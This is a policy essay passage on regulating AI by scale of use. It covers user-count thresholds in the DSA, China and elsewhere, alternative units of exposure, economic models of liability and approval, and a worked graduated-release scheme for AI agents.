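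Chinese providers must also submit an assessment before launch, as Latham & Watkins explain, so both numbers matter less than they appear to. Han Kun (2026) lists further triggers, including new features, major technical changes and possible risks to national security. Reaching 100,000 monthly users therefore prompts another assessment of a service regulators already know about. This seems sensible, since the first assessment can't contain evidence of how the public uses the product. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the draft required an assessment to cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service.

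The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft would also give services the much smaller duty of reminding a user to take a break after two hours of continuous use. This threshold is based on one person's use rather than the whole population's, which makes sense if the worry is emotional dependence. A companion app with 50,000 users who each spend six hours a day on it could cause more emotional dependence than a search engine with 50 million users.

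California counts monthly visitors or users of a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state, and the wording doesn't seem to require those users to be Californian. The state's duties concern labeling, so the threshold mostly spares small companies the cost of building a detection tool. South Korea counts average daily users over the last three months of the previous year. An app that people open one day a week on average needs 7 million weekly users to reach a daily average of 1 million. The Korean law's safety duties for the most powerful models depend on training compute, not user numbers.

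China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users is 1/450 of the DSA's 45 million. Some of that difference makes sense, because a companion app can harm its users one at a time, and 100,000 is already a lot of people. The DSA is also meant to protect elections and public debate, where reach across the population matters more. But neither number came from measured rates of harm, and it would be hard to show that 45 million is a better choice than 30 million.

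### Zalando and the 30 million

The German clothing retailer Zalando sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers. Only hosting the other sellers makes it a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users and designated Zalando in April 2023. Zalando said the number was about 30 million, which it had estimated from other sellers' share of sales.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission against Zalando. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that a product sold by both Zalando and another company had a single page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. Zalando planned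 to appeal, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2025).

The European Commission's list of designated services now gives two user counts for Zalando, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. The retail count is higher than Reddit's 57.2 million, but the third-party count is less than half of Reddit's and well below the threshold for designation.

Under the ruling, a company that keeps poor records bears the consequences. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer that couldn't say how many of its users run agents would have to count all its users. This is a good rule when a regulator has no other way to check, but it also encourages companies to track people more closely.

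Most of the numbers on the list come from the companies themselves, and the Commission says that publishing them doesn't mean it accepts how they were calculated. It has overridden some providers' numbers, and lists Pornhub as "above 45" million by its own determination. The DSA lets the Commission set a standard counting method through a type of secondary law called a delegated act. In 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because the Commission had set the method for counting their users through a different kind of act.

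A precise user count matters only near the threshold. ChatGPT would still qualify if OpenAI had overstated its search users threefold, but a 4% error could change whether Roblox qualifies.

### Choosing a unit

These laws all count people or businesses, but a regulator could count other things, such as requests, the amount of text processed or actions taken. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million monthly users who each ask 30 questions a month, and each answer takes 500 tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. Suppose also that an agent service has 500,000 users who each assign it 40 tasks a month. Each task takes half an hour, 100,000 tokens and 50 actions in other systems, such as editing a file or placing an order. One action in 20 sends a message to somebody who doesn't use the service.

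| Per month | Chatbot | Agent service |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 500,000 |
| Queries or tasks | 1.5 billion | 20 million |
| Tokens | 750 billion | 2 trillion |
| Agent-hours | None | 10 million |
| Actions in other systems | None | 1 billion |
| Messages to people who aren't users | None | 50 million |

The chatbot has a hundred times as many users, but the agent service handles more than twice as many tokens. A threshold of 45 million users would cover only the chatbot. That would suit a law about election misinformation, where the number of voters who hear a false claim matters, but not a law about deleted files or mistaken payments, which only the agent service can cause.

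Each unit has its own weaknesses:

- **Users** are easy to explain and suit harms that spread across a population. But a person who asks one question a month counts as much as one who talks to a chatbot all night.
- **Queries** match the way developers test models, so a regulator can multiply a failure rate per query by the number of queries. However, a harm that builds up over a long conversation doesn't belong to any one query.
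- **Tokens** are the easiest to audit because companies use them to bill customers. They measure the amount of computing better than the amount of danger, and a model that reasons at length before it answers will use far more of them for the same reply.
- **Agent-hours** show how long a system had the chance to do damage, but a faster agent that does the same work in half the time would seem to have halved its exposure.
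- **Actions** are probably the best unit for agents, as long as the regulator separates reading a web page from sending money.
- **People affected who aren't users** are the hardest to count. A developer's logs may show that an agent sent 50 million messages, but not how many different people received them or whether anyone was harmed.

No single unit is suitable for every AI product, but a developer could report users, queries and actions together at little extra cost.

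### Use that the developer can't see

Many people use a model without visiting its developer's website. A bank may build its customer service on a rented model, in which case the developer sees the bank's queries but not its customers. Annex XIII of the AI Act partly addresses this by counting business users, but it counts a bank with 100 million customers the same as a shop with ten. The number of queries would measure scale better, or the developer could require its largest business customers to report how many people they serve.

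The DSA handles some of these cases through the platform that offers the AI model. X was already a designated platform, so in January 2026 the Commission could open an investigation into Grok as part of X without designating Grok itself. This works if the platform is large enough to be designated. If a thousand small apps use the same model, each could stay far below 45 million users while a fault in the model reached more people than any designated service does.

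For some services, the Commission counts only the users of a single feature. It designated WhatsApp on the basis of 51.7 million users of Channels, which broadcasts posts to followers. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) adds that the Commission can investigate the functions behind a designated service and, where applicable, any related system. Counting by feature keeps private messages out of a law about public content, but adding or dropping a feature can then change whether a service qualifies.

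Open-weight models that people run on their own computers produce no central record of use. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and people also share copies. Surveys could give a rough estimate, but by the time they showed wide use, nobody could recall the copies, so a duty triggered by user numbers would achieve little.

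Privacy is a problem even when a developer runs the service itself. To count people accurately, the developer has to recognise the same person on a phone, a laptop and a work account. The DSA expressly doesn't require companies to track individuals to count them, so they may count some people more than once. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who weren't logged in, and nobody can tell from those figures how many different people used the site.

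Counts of queries, tokens and actions avoid this problem because they don't depend on who is using the service. The conflict is greatest for people who never signed up. Counting how many different women appeared in Grok's sexualized images would have required identifying them, which would have further invaded their privacy.

### Staying just below the threshold

A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor rules apply once a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor.

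Some of those firms may have been larger than they claimed. Other French researchers found that the gap at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in the numbers firms declared themselves. Companies could similarly under-report their users if a law relies on self-reported numbers.

American companies behaved similarly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting. Regulators gave companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands extra time to comply. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies with an incentive to stay small invested less and paid more cash to shareholders.

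An AI developer seems less likely to turn customers away, because each user can bring in revenue and a fast-growing product may pass a threshold before its managers have thought about it. OpenAI's declared count nearly tripled between two consecutive reports. A developer could more easily lower its reported count by leaving out people without accounts or by splitting one product into several. The DSA counts each service separately, so a company with 60 million users could in principle divide them between two apps, and neither would qualify.

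The Commission's list can't show whether this happens, because it contains only services that the Commission has designated at some point. Two of them, Roblox and the pornography site XNXX, are close to the threshold, with XNXX reporting exactly 45 million users. Smaller platforms also have to publish their counts, so a researcher could collect them and check whether unusually many services report between 40 and 45 million users. There may be too few services of that size to give a clear answer.

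The incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how much changes there. In China, a companion app gains little by stopping at 99,000 monthly users, because it already had to submit an assessment at launch. Under the DSA, reaching 45 million users brings annual audits, a supervisory fee and possible fines of up to 6% of revenue all at once. A service keeps its designation until it has stayed below 45 million for a full year, so a company at least cannot escape these duties after one quiet season.

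### Estimating exposure and harm separately

A user count can trigger a duty, and it also helps a regulator interpret incident reports, as mileage does for crash reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that reported incidents can rise because people report more of them, because people use the system more, or because the system does more harm per use.

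They therefore estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the trends. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use has risen. The result places each problem in one of four groups:

| | Use rising | Use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period, which requires choosing a unit of exposure. In the main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the harm is a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The count excludes the billions of other conversations, where this harm is much less likely.

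| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reports in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

By these estimates, each conversation became safer while the total number of bad replies grew, though somebody who looked only at the incident database would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the problem as mitigating, but they stress that a mitigating problem can still be large and growing. Limits on access may help if rising use is driving the harm, but if harm per use is rising, the developer needs to fix the product.

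The example's numbers are much less reliable than its method. Nobody outside the companies can count these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for signs of suicidal planning to every chatbot in both years. They took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high.

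The two estimates aren't really separate here either, because the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad replies. The finding that conversations became safer therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave the "mitigating" label a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10% and "unclassifiable" 32%. Their simulation treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, but an error in the number of conversations would affect both and largely cancel out of the rate. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the test results represent real use.

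The method also works poorly for deliberate attacks. Attackers don't report how often they try, and most of their failures go unnoticed, so there is no good measure of exposure. Neither cyberattacks nor deepfake scams could be classified.

Companies already have better data on ordinary chatbot use. OpenAI could publish how many conversations about suicide its detection system finds each month and the share that got a bad reply. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data under the DSA to study systemic risks from ChatGPT. Their access to these two numbers may depend on whether the Commission decides that the chat function is part of the search engine.

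## Combining gates with duties that grow with use

For decades, economists have studied how to combine early and late controls, usually as a choice between safety rules before an accident and payment after it.

### Safety rules and liability

In Shavell's classic comparison, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

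Liability lets a company that expects to pay for accidents choose its own precautions, which is an advantage because a developer usually knows its own model better than any official does. The case for regulation is stronger when a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. If a developer with $10 billion of assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $10 million. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million on prevention. Many victims would also never sue, because slow harms such as depression are hard to trace to a chatbot.

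Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators lack information and companies don't always pay for all the harm they cause. Using both is generally better. But lawsuits can deter useful products if courts make mistakes that companies can't predict. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, therefore suggest that a company that meets a safety standard should sometimes face smaller penalties or none. This is reasonable only if the standard is good, which is hard to guarantee for frontier AI.

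Liability can also affect how much of an activity takes place. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of drivers and pedestrians. Suppose a trip is worth $2 to a careful driver and creates $3 of expected harm to pedestrians. The driver would take the trip under negligence, because they would owe nothing, and society would lose $1, but they would stay at home under strict liability. Strict liability would also lead taxi companies to raise their fares to cover the cost of accidents, so people would take fewer taxis.

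A developer that has taken reasonable care is in the same position as that driver. It has no financial reason under negligence to consider the harm that another 100 million users will cause. Strict liability makes the developer pay for every extra harmful event, and so works like an exposure-based duty with no threshold for a company to stay below.

Strict liability has limits even in theory. Shavell proves that when the victims' behavior also affects the risk, no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity. If developers had to compensate users for every mistake an AI agent made, users would have less reason to be selective about what they asked it to do. Money also can't compensate somebody who has died.

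### Approval, withdrawal and liability in one model

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) combines testing before release with learning afterwards. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. At each moment before release, an ideal planner can reject the product, pay for more testing or approve it. After release, the planner can leave it on sale or withdraw it permanently.

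Information arrives as a noisy signal. Over a short time dt, the signal changes by

±μ dt + random noise

with a plus sign if the product is good and a minus sign if it is bad. The larger μ is, the faster the truth emerges, and μ can differ before and after release. The planner uses the signal to update q, the probability that the product is good. Learning after release has no direct cost, but if the product is bad, the public suffers while the planner learns.

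Suppose a good product brings society $2 million a day and a bad one costs it $3 million. The expected daily benefit is 2q − 3(1 − q), which is zero when q is 60%. The planner waits until q is somewhat below 60% before withdrawing the product, since withdrawal is permanent and a little more experience might show that the product is good.

Approval requires a higher probability than staying on sale, because before release the planner can always ask for another test that doesn't expose the public. The threshold for abandoning testing is the lowest of the three, because testing a doubtful product costs money but, in the model, harms nobody. A product can therefore stay on the market with evidence too weak to have got it approved, so regulators need separate standards for letting a product grow and for pulling it back.

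Real companies don't share the planner's incentives. In the model, the company earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. The best remedy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company:

- If outsiders gain little, the regulator should approve and withdraw products at the planner's ideal points, and liability should discourage companies from testing weak products for too long in the hope of a lucky result.
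- If outsiders gain a lot, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability should be zero and both standards should be more lenient than the ideal. Otherwise companies would give up on promising products too early.

AI developers might claim the second case, since their products could bring large benefits to people who never pay for them. But the argument for leniency is that companies would otherwise do too little testing and development. The leading AI companies show little sign of losing interest in development. Henry and colleagues also note that research subsidies would weaken the case for lenient approval.

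They find that real regulation tends to be lenient where it exists, and give aircraft as an example. Boeing's 737 MAX won certification 394 days after its first flight, and the US government grounded it after two fatal crashes. Regulators may behave as the model predicts, but that doesn't show they are right to. The model also assumes that everyone can see the test results and that the regulator wants what is best for society and has the expertise to judge it.

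This model's most important limitation for deciding how duties should grow is that a product is either on the market or off it. A bad product in the model therefore does as much damage each day in its first week as in its fifth year, however many customers it has gained.

### Releasing a product to some people first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, bring in the number of users. In their model the harm to outsiders grows in proportion to use, and a developer can learn about that harm from a limited release. If k users are enough to guarantee an answer, a test with m users gives one with probability

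(m/k)^α

where α is less than 1. For example, if k is a million and α is one half, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of giving an answer but causes only 1% of the harm that a test with a million would. Small trials are therefore good value, though they often fail to settle the question.

Under the best policy, the regulator first decides whether the developer can release the product to everyone or must start with a limited group, then uses what it learns to allow wider release or order a withdrawal. A tax on harm doesn't work as well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a sign that companies sometimes limit a release voluntarily.

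Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reach a related result in *Robust Technology Regulation*, where they look for the policy that works best if the regulator has no idea what the company will learn. Under that policy, the company develops the technology freely up to a hard quota, then stops, however confident it is. The regulator changes the quota only when its own beliefs about safety change. Nevada's first-year caps on robotaxi fleets, by contrast, don't depend on what anyone learns.

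The quota protects against rare, extreme harms. If a technology might cause one disaster in ten years, most months will pass without one, and each will make the company a little more confident. A regulator who relied on that confidence would allow growth until the disaster happened. The regulator needs direct access to the company's data to form its own view, and for this kind of harm it needs evidence other than a clean record.

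### Why drug approval is difficult to copy

Several people have proposed an AI regulator modelled on the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and can veto a company's next step based on the results. This gives companies strong reasons to behave well. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so even a rich one needs to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the system would currently work for frontier AI.

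Their first difficulty is defining the product. Unlike a drug, an AI model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to new software, and the company making those changes may not be the original developer. It isn't clear when the changed model needs a new approval.

The second is deep uncertainty. Drug regulators know where to look for most risks, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probability. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms from frontier AI, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials ran stress tests on financial institutions but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers could make the same kind of mistake.

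The third is that harm may spread. A dangerous model built in a country with weak rules could affect people everywhere, so one country's approval system would protect its citizens less than drug approval does. Developers might also move their work abroad. Someone could steal an unapproved model and use it, whereas an abandoned drug usually harms no one.

These are good reasons not to center an oversight system on one approval decision, but they are weaker objections to a gate with a narrow purpose, such as finding out whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Testers can establish that without estimating the probability of every possible harm.

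Carpenter and Ezell leave open the option of requiring approval later, once regulators have learned from lighter measures, including incident reports, registration and better evaluation methods. US drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not veto new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that drugs work followed in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually has a serious weakness, because the worst harms might be hard to recover from.

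### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers, which avoids much of the trouble with defining a product. They compare AI companies to banks. A manufacturer can do little to make a drug more dangerous once it has shipped, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring, protection against new attacks and the company's other systems.

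Under their approach, a covered developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or offering to the public. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to judge whether the decision had produced a "new model". The required safeguards could range from disclosure alone to having a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or even to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants.

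Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company could split its research spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. But courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. The second, which they take more seriously, is that dangerous capabilities could spread to models far behind the frontier, built by smaller companies. They have no very good answer for those models.

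A spending trigger is best suited to risks that exist before a product is released, such as theft or careless internal use. It does little to address the risks of a model that is cheap to train but has 100 million users. The developer of that model should have duties based on use, and a large developer with a popular product would have both those duties and the ones triggered by spending.

### A graduated release with numbers

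Suppose a company wants to launch a hosted AI agent that books travel and pays bills. Before launch, the agent completes 10,000 realistic test tasks without an "event", meaning a mistake that costs somebody about $10,000. Evaluators separately check it for dangerous capabilities. The company can then increase the agent's use tenfold after each satisfactory month.

In the table, the evidence comes from the previous level of use. It rules out event rates above the one shown, with 95% confidence.

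| Tasks a month | Evidence | Highest event rate left | Events a month at that rate | Added duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 tests, no events | 1 in 3,333 | 30 | Report every event, and show that it can withdraw the agent within a day |
| 1 million | 100,000 tasks, no events | 1 in 33,333 | 30 | Report the number of tasks each month |
| 10 million | 1 million tasks, no events | 1 in 333,333 | 30 | Plant staged mistakes in the logs to see how many the monitoring misses |
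| 100 million | 10 million tasks, no events | 1 in 3.3 million | 30 | Pay for an outside audit of the counts, and study slow harms with a comparison group |
| 1 billion | 100 million tasks, 5 events | 1 in 9.5 million | 105 | Pass a review by the regulator first |

While the record stays clean, the evidence allows at most 30 expected events at each step, because each step multiplies use by ten and divides the highest remaining rate by ten. If the company had gone straight from its 10,000 tests to a billion tasks a month, the evidence would have allowed up to 300,000 events a month. The chance that a higher rate goes undetected despite a clean record at any point in the release is at most 5%. A higher rate missed at one step would probably produce at least 30 events in the next.

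All this assumes that the company notices the events. If it finds only one in ten, the true rate could be ten times the rate in the table, or 300 instead of 30. The staged mistakes are meant to measure the share of events it finds.

By the last row the agent has caused five events, so the rule of three no longer applies. The equivalent upper limit for five events is about 10.5 per 100 million tasks.

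The company can move to the next level of use without asking the regulator if the upper estimate for events at that level is no more than 50 a month. A month with no events gives an upper estimate of 30 and a month with one gives 47, so the company can proceed in either case. Two events give 63, so the company stays at its current level until the regulator has reviewed the case.

The reviewer should ask what people would use instead of the agent. If older booking tools make a costly mistake once in a million tasks, moving a billion tasks to the agent would cut the number of costly mistakes from 1,000 to at most 105, and blocking it would do more harm than good. If the older tools make such a mistake only once in 50 million tasks, they would make 20 over the same billion tasks, and the company should fix the agent before its use grows.

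If the company counts more events in a month than the table allows, either the evidence for the last step was wrong or something has changed. The company must then restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, or cut use to the previous level if no earlier version is safe. Suppose that at 100 million tasks a month, a new habit among users raises the event rate to 1 in 100,000, or about 33 events a day. The company would reach its monthly limit of 30 within a day. If it waited for the monthly report to act, there would be about 1,000 events.

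Between 2 and 30 events, the agent stays on sale, but its use can't grow without a review. Henry and colleagues find the same kind of gap between the standards for approval and withdrawal.

Going back is expensive for customers who depend on the agent. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision about an activity that is costly to undo and whose effects become clear only once it is under way. Such a promise might suit a merger, but it would be unwise for software that changes every month. Requiring the company to keep a working fallback is a better way to reduce the cost of going back.

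**Major updates.** A new version hasn't earned the old version's record, but sending a popular service back to 100,000 tasks a month after every update would make it unusable. The company can instead introduce the new version gradually. A service with a billion tasks a month handles about 100 million every three days:

1. The new version completes 100,000 test tasks without an event.
2. It handles 1% of the traffic for three days, or 1 million tasks.
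3. It handles 10% for the next three days, or 10 million tasks.
4. It takes over completely.

If every step is clean, the evidence at each one rules out more than 30 events in the next three days, and the update reaches all users in six days. A service with only a million tasks a month handles about 100,000 in three days, so it could release an update to all its users after 10,000 clean tests.

The company can follow this procedure for every change, so nobody has to define what counts as a major change. It needs to test again for dangerous capabilities only if the update gives the agent new abilities, tools or permissions, or removes a safeguard. Three days is too short to reveal slow harms, so the company should also keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months as a comparison.

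None of these rules would work for a model with published weights, or for harms so severe that a single event is unacceptable. In those cases, oversight depends on capability tests before release, or even before internal use.

### Costs of the design

**Delayed benefits.** The agent spends four months at lower levels before it can handle a billion tasks a month. If customers had wanted that many from the first day, they would miss about 3.9 billion tasks, worth $390 million at 10 cents each. If each level lasted three days instead of a month, the loss would be $39 million.

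Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has the worst event rate its tests allow, 1 in 3,333. At that rate, an immediate full release would cause 10,000 events and $100 million of damage a day. If the company took a week to notice, the damage would be $700 million, so the expected loss is $70 million. Avoiding that loss justifies a delay of 12 days but not of four months. If the company would notice within a day, the expected loss is only $10 million, which doesn't justify even the 12-day delay.

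Each step should therefore last about as long as the harm takes to appear, and better monitoring allows faster growth. The delay costs less when users already have an older model. If the new one is worth only 1 cent more per task, a four-month delay costs $39 million.

An outside audit that costs $1 million a year would add 83 cents to the cost of each task for a company with 100,000 tasks a month, which could easily put it out of business. For a company with 100 million tasks a month, where the audit duty begins, it would add less than a tenth of a cent. Small companies would still have to test their products, be able to withdraw them, and report events.

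A company takes on more duties as it grows, so it might try to stay below the next level. It has less reason to do so if each level adds only one fairly cheap duty. Counting tasks from billing records would prevent some of the arguments companies and regulators have had over user numbers.

A regulator can require very little if it has no staff to review the results. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the federal center that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that European officials have probably counted on watching only a few leading companies. If developers can reach the frontier without ever-larger training runs, there may soon be many more.

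Tenfold steps help because there are only four between 100,000 and a billion tasks a month, compared with 13 if a review came at every doubling. Most steps would need no decision from the regulator. Unlike the FDA's abandoned review at 10,000 patients, a review here would happen only if the number of events justified it.

**Safer products that are popular.** The most obvious complaint about exposure-based duties is that they penalise a product for being good. If people switch to the safest agent, it will have the most users and so the most scrutiny, while a worse competitor escapes attention. This would happen if duties depended on use alone, but they can depend on the event rate and exposure together:

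| | Popular agent | Niche agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Highest event rate the evidence allows | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Events a month at that rate | 20 | 100 |

A rule based on use would send inspectors to the popular agent, while one based on the last row would send them to the niche agent, which could be causing five times as much harm with a hundredth of the use.

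Sometimes the safer product will still have the larger total number of events. It should then get more monitoring, but a decision to cap or withdraw it should depend mainly on how its event rate compares with the alternatives' rates, because capping the safest agent would push its users towards more dangerous ones.

Using the upper limit of the rate instead of the best guess also gives companies a reason to collect good data. A company that counts its events badly gets a higher limit and the duties that come with it. If a company halves its limit, by making the agent safer or measuring its safety more precisely, it can double its use without taking on more duties.
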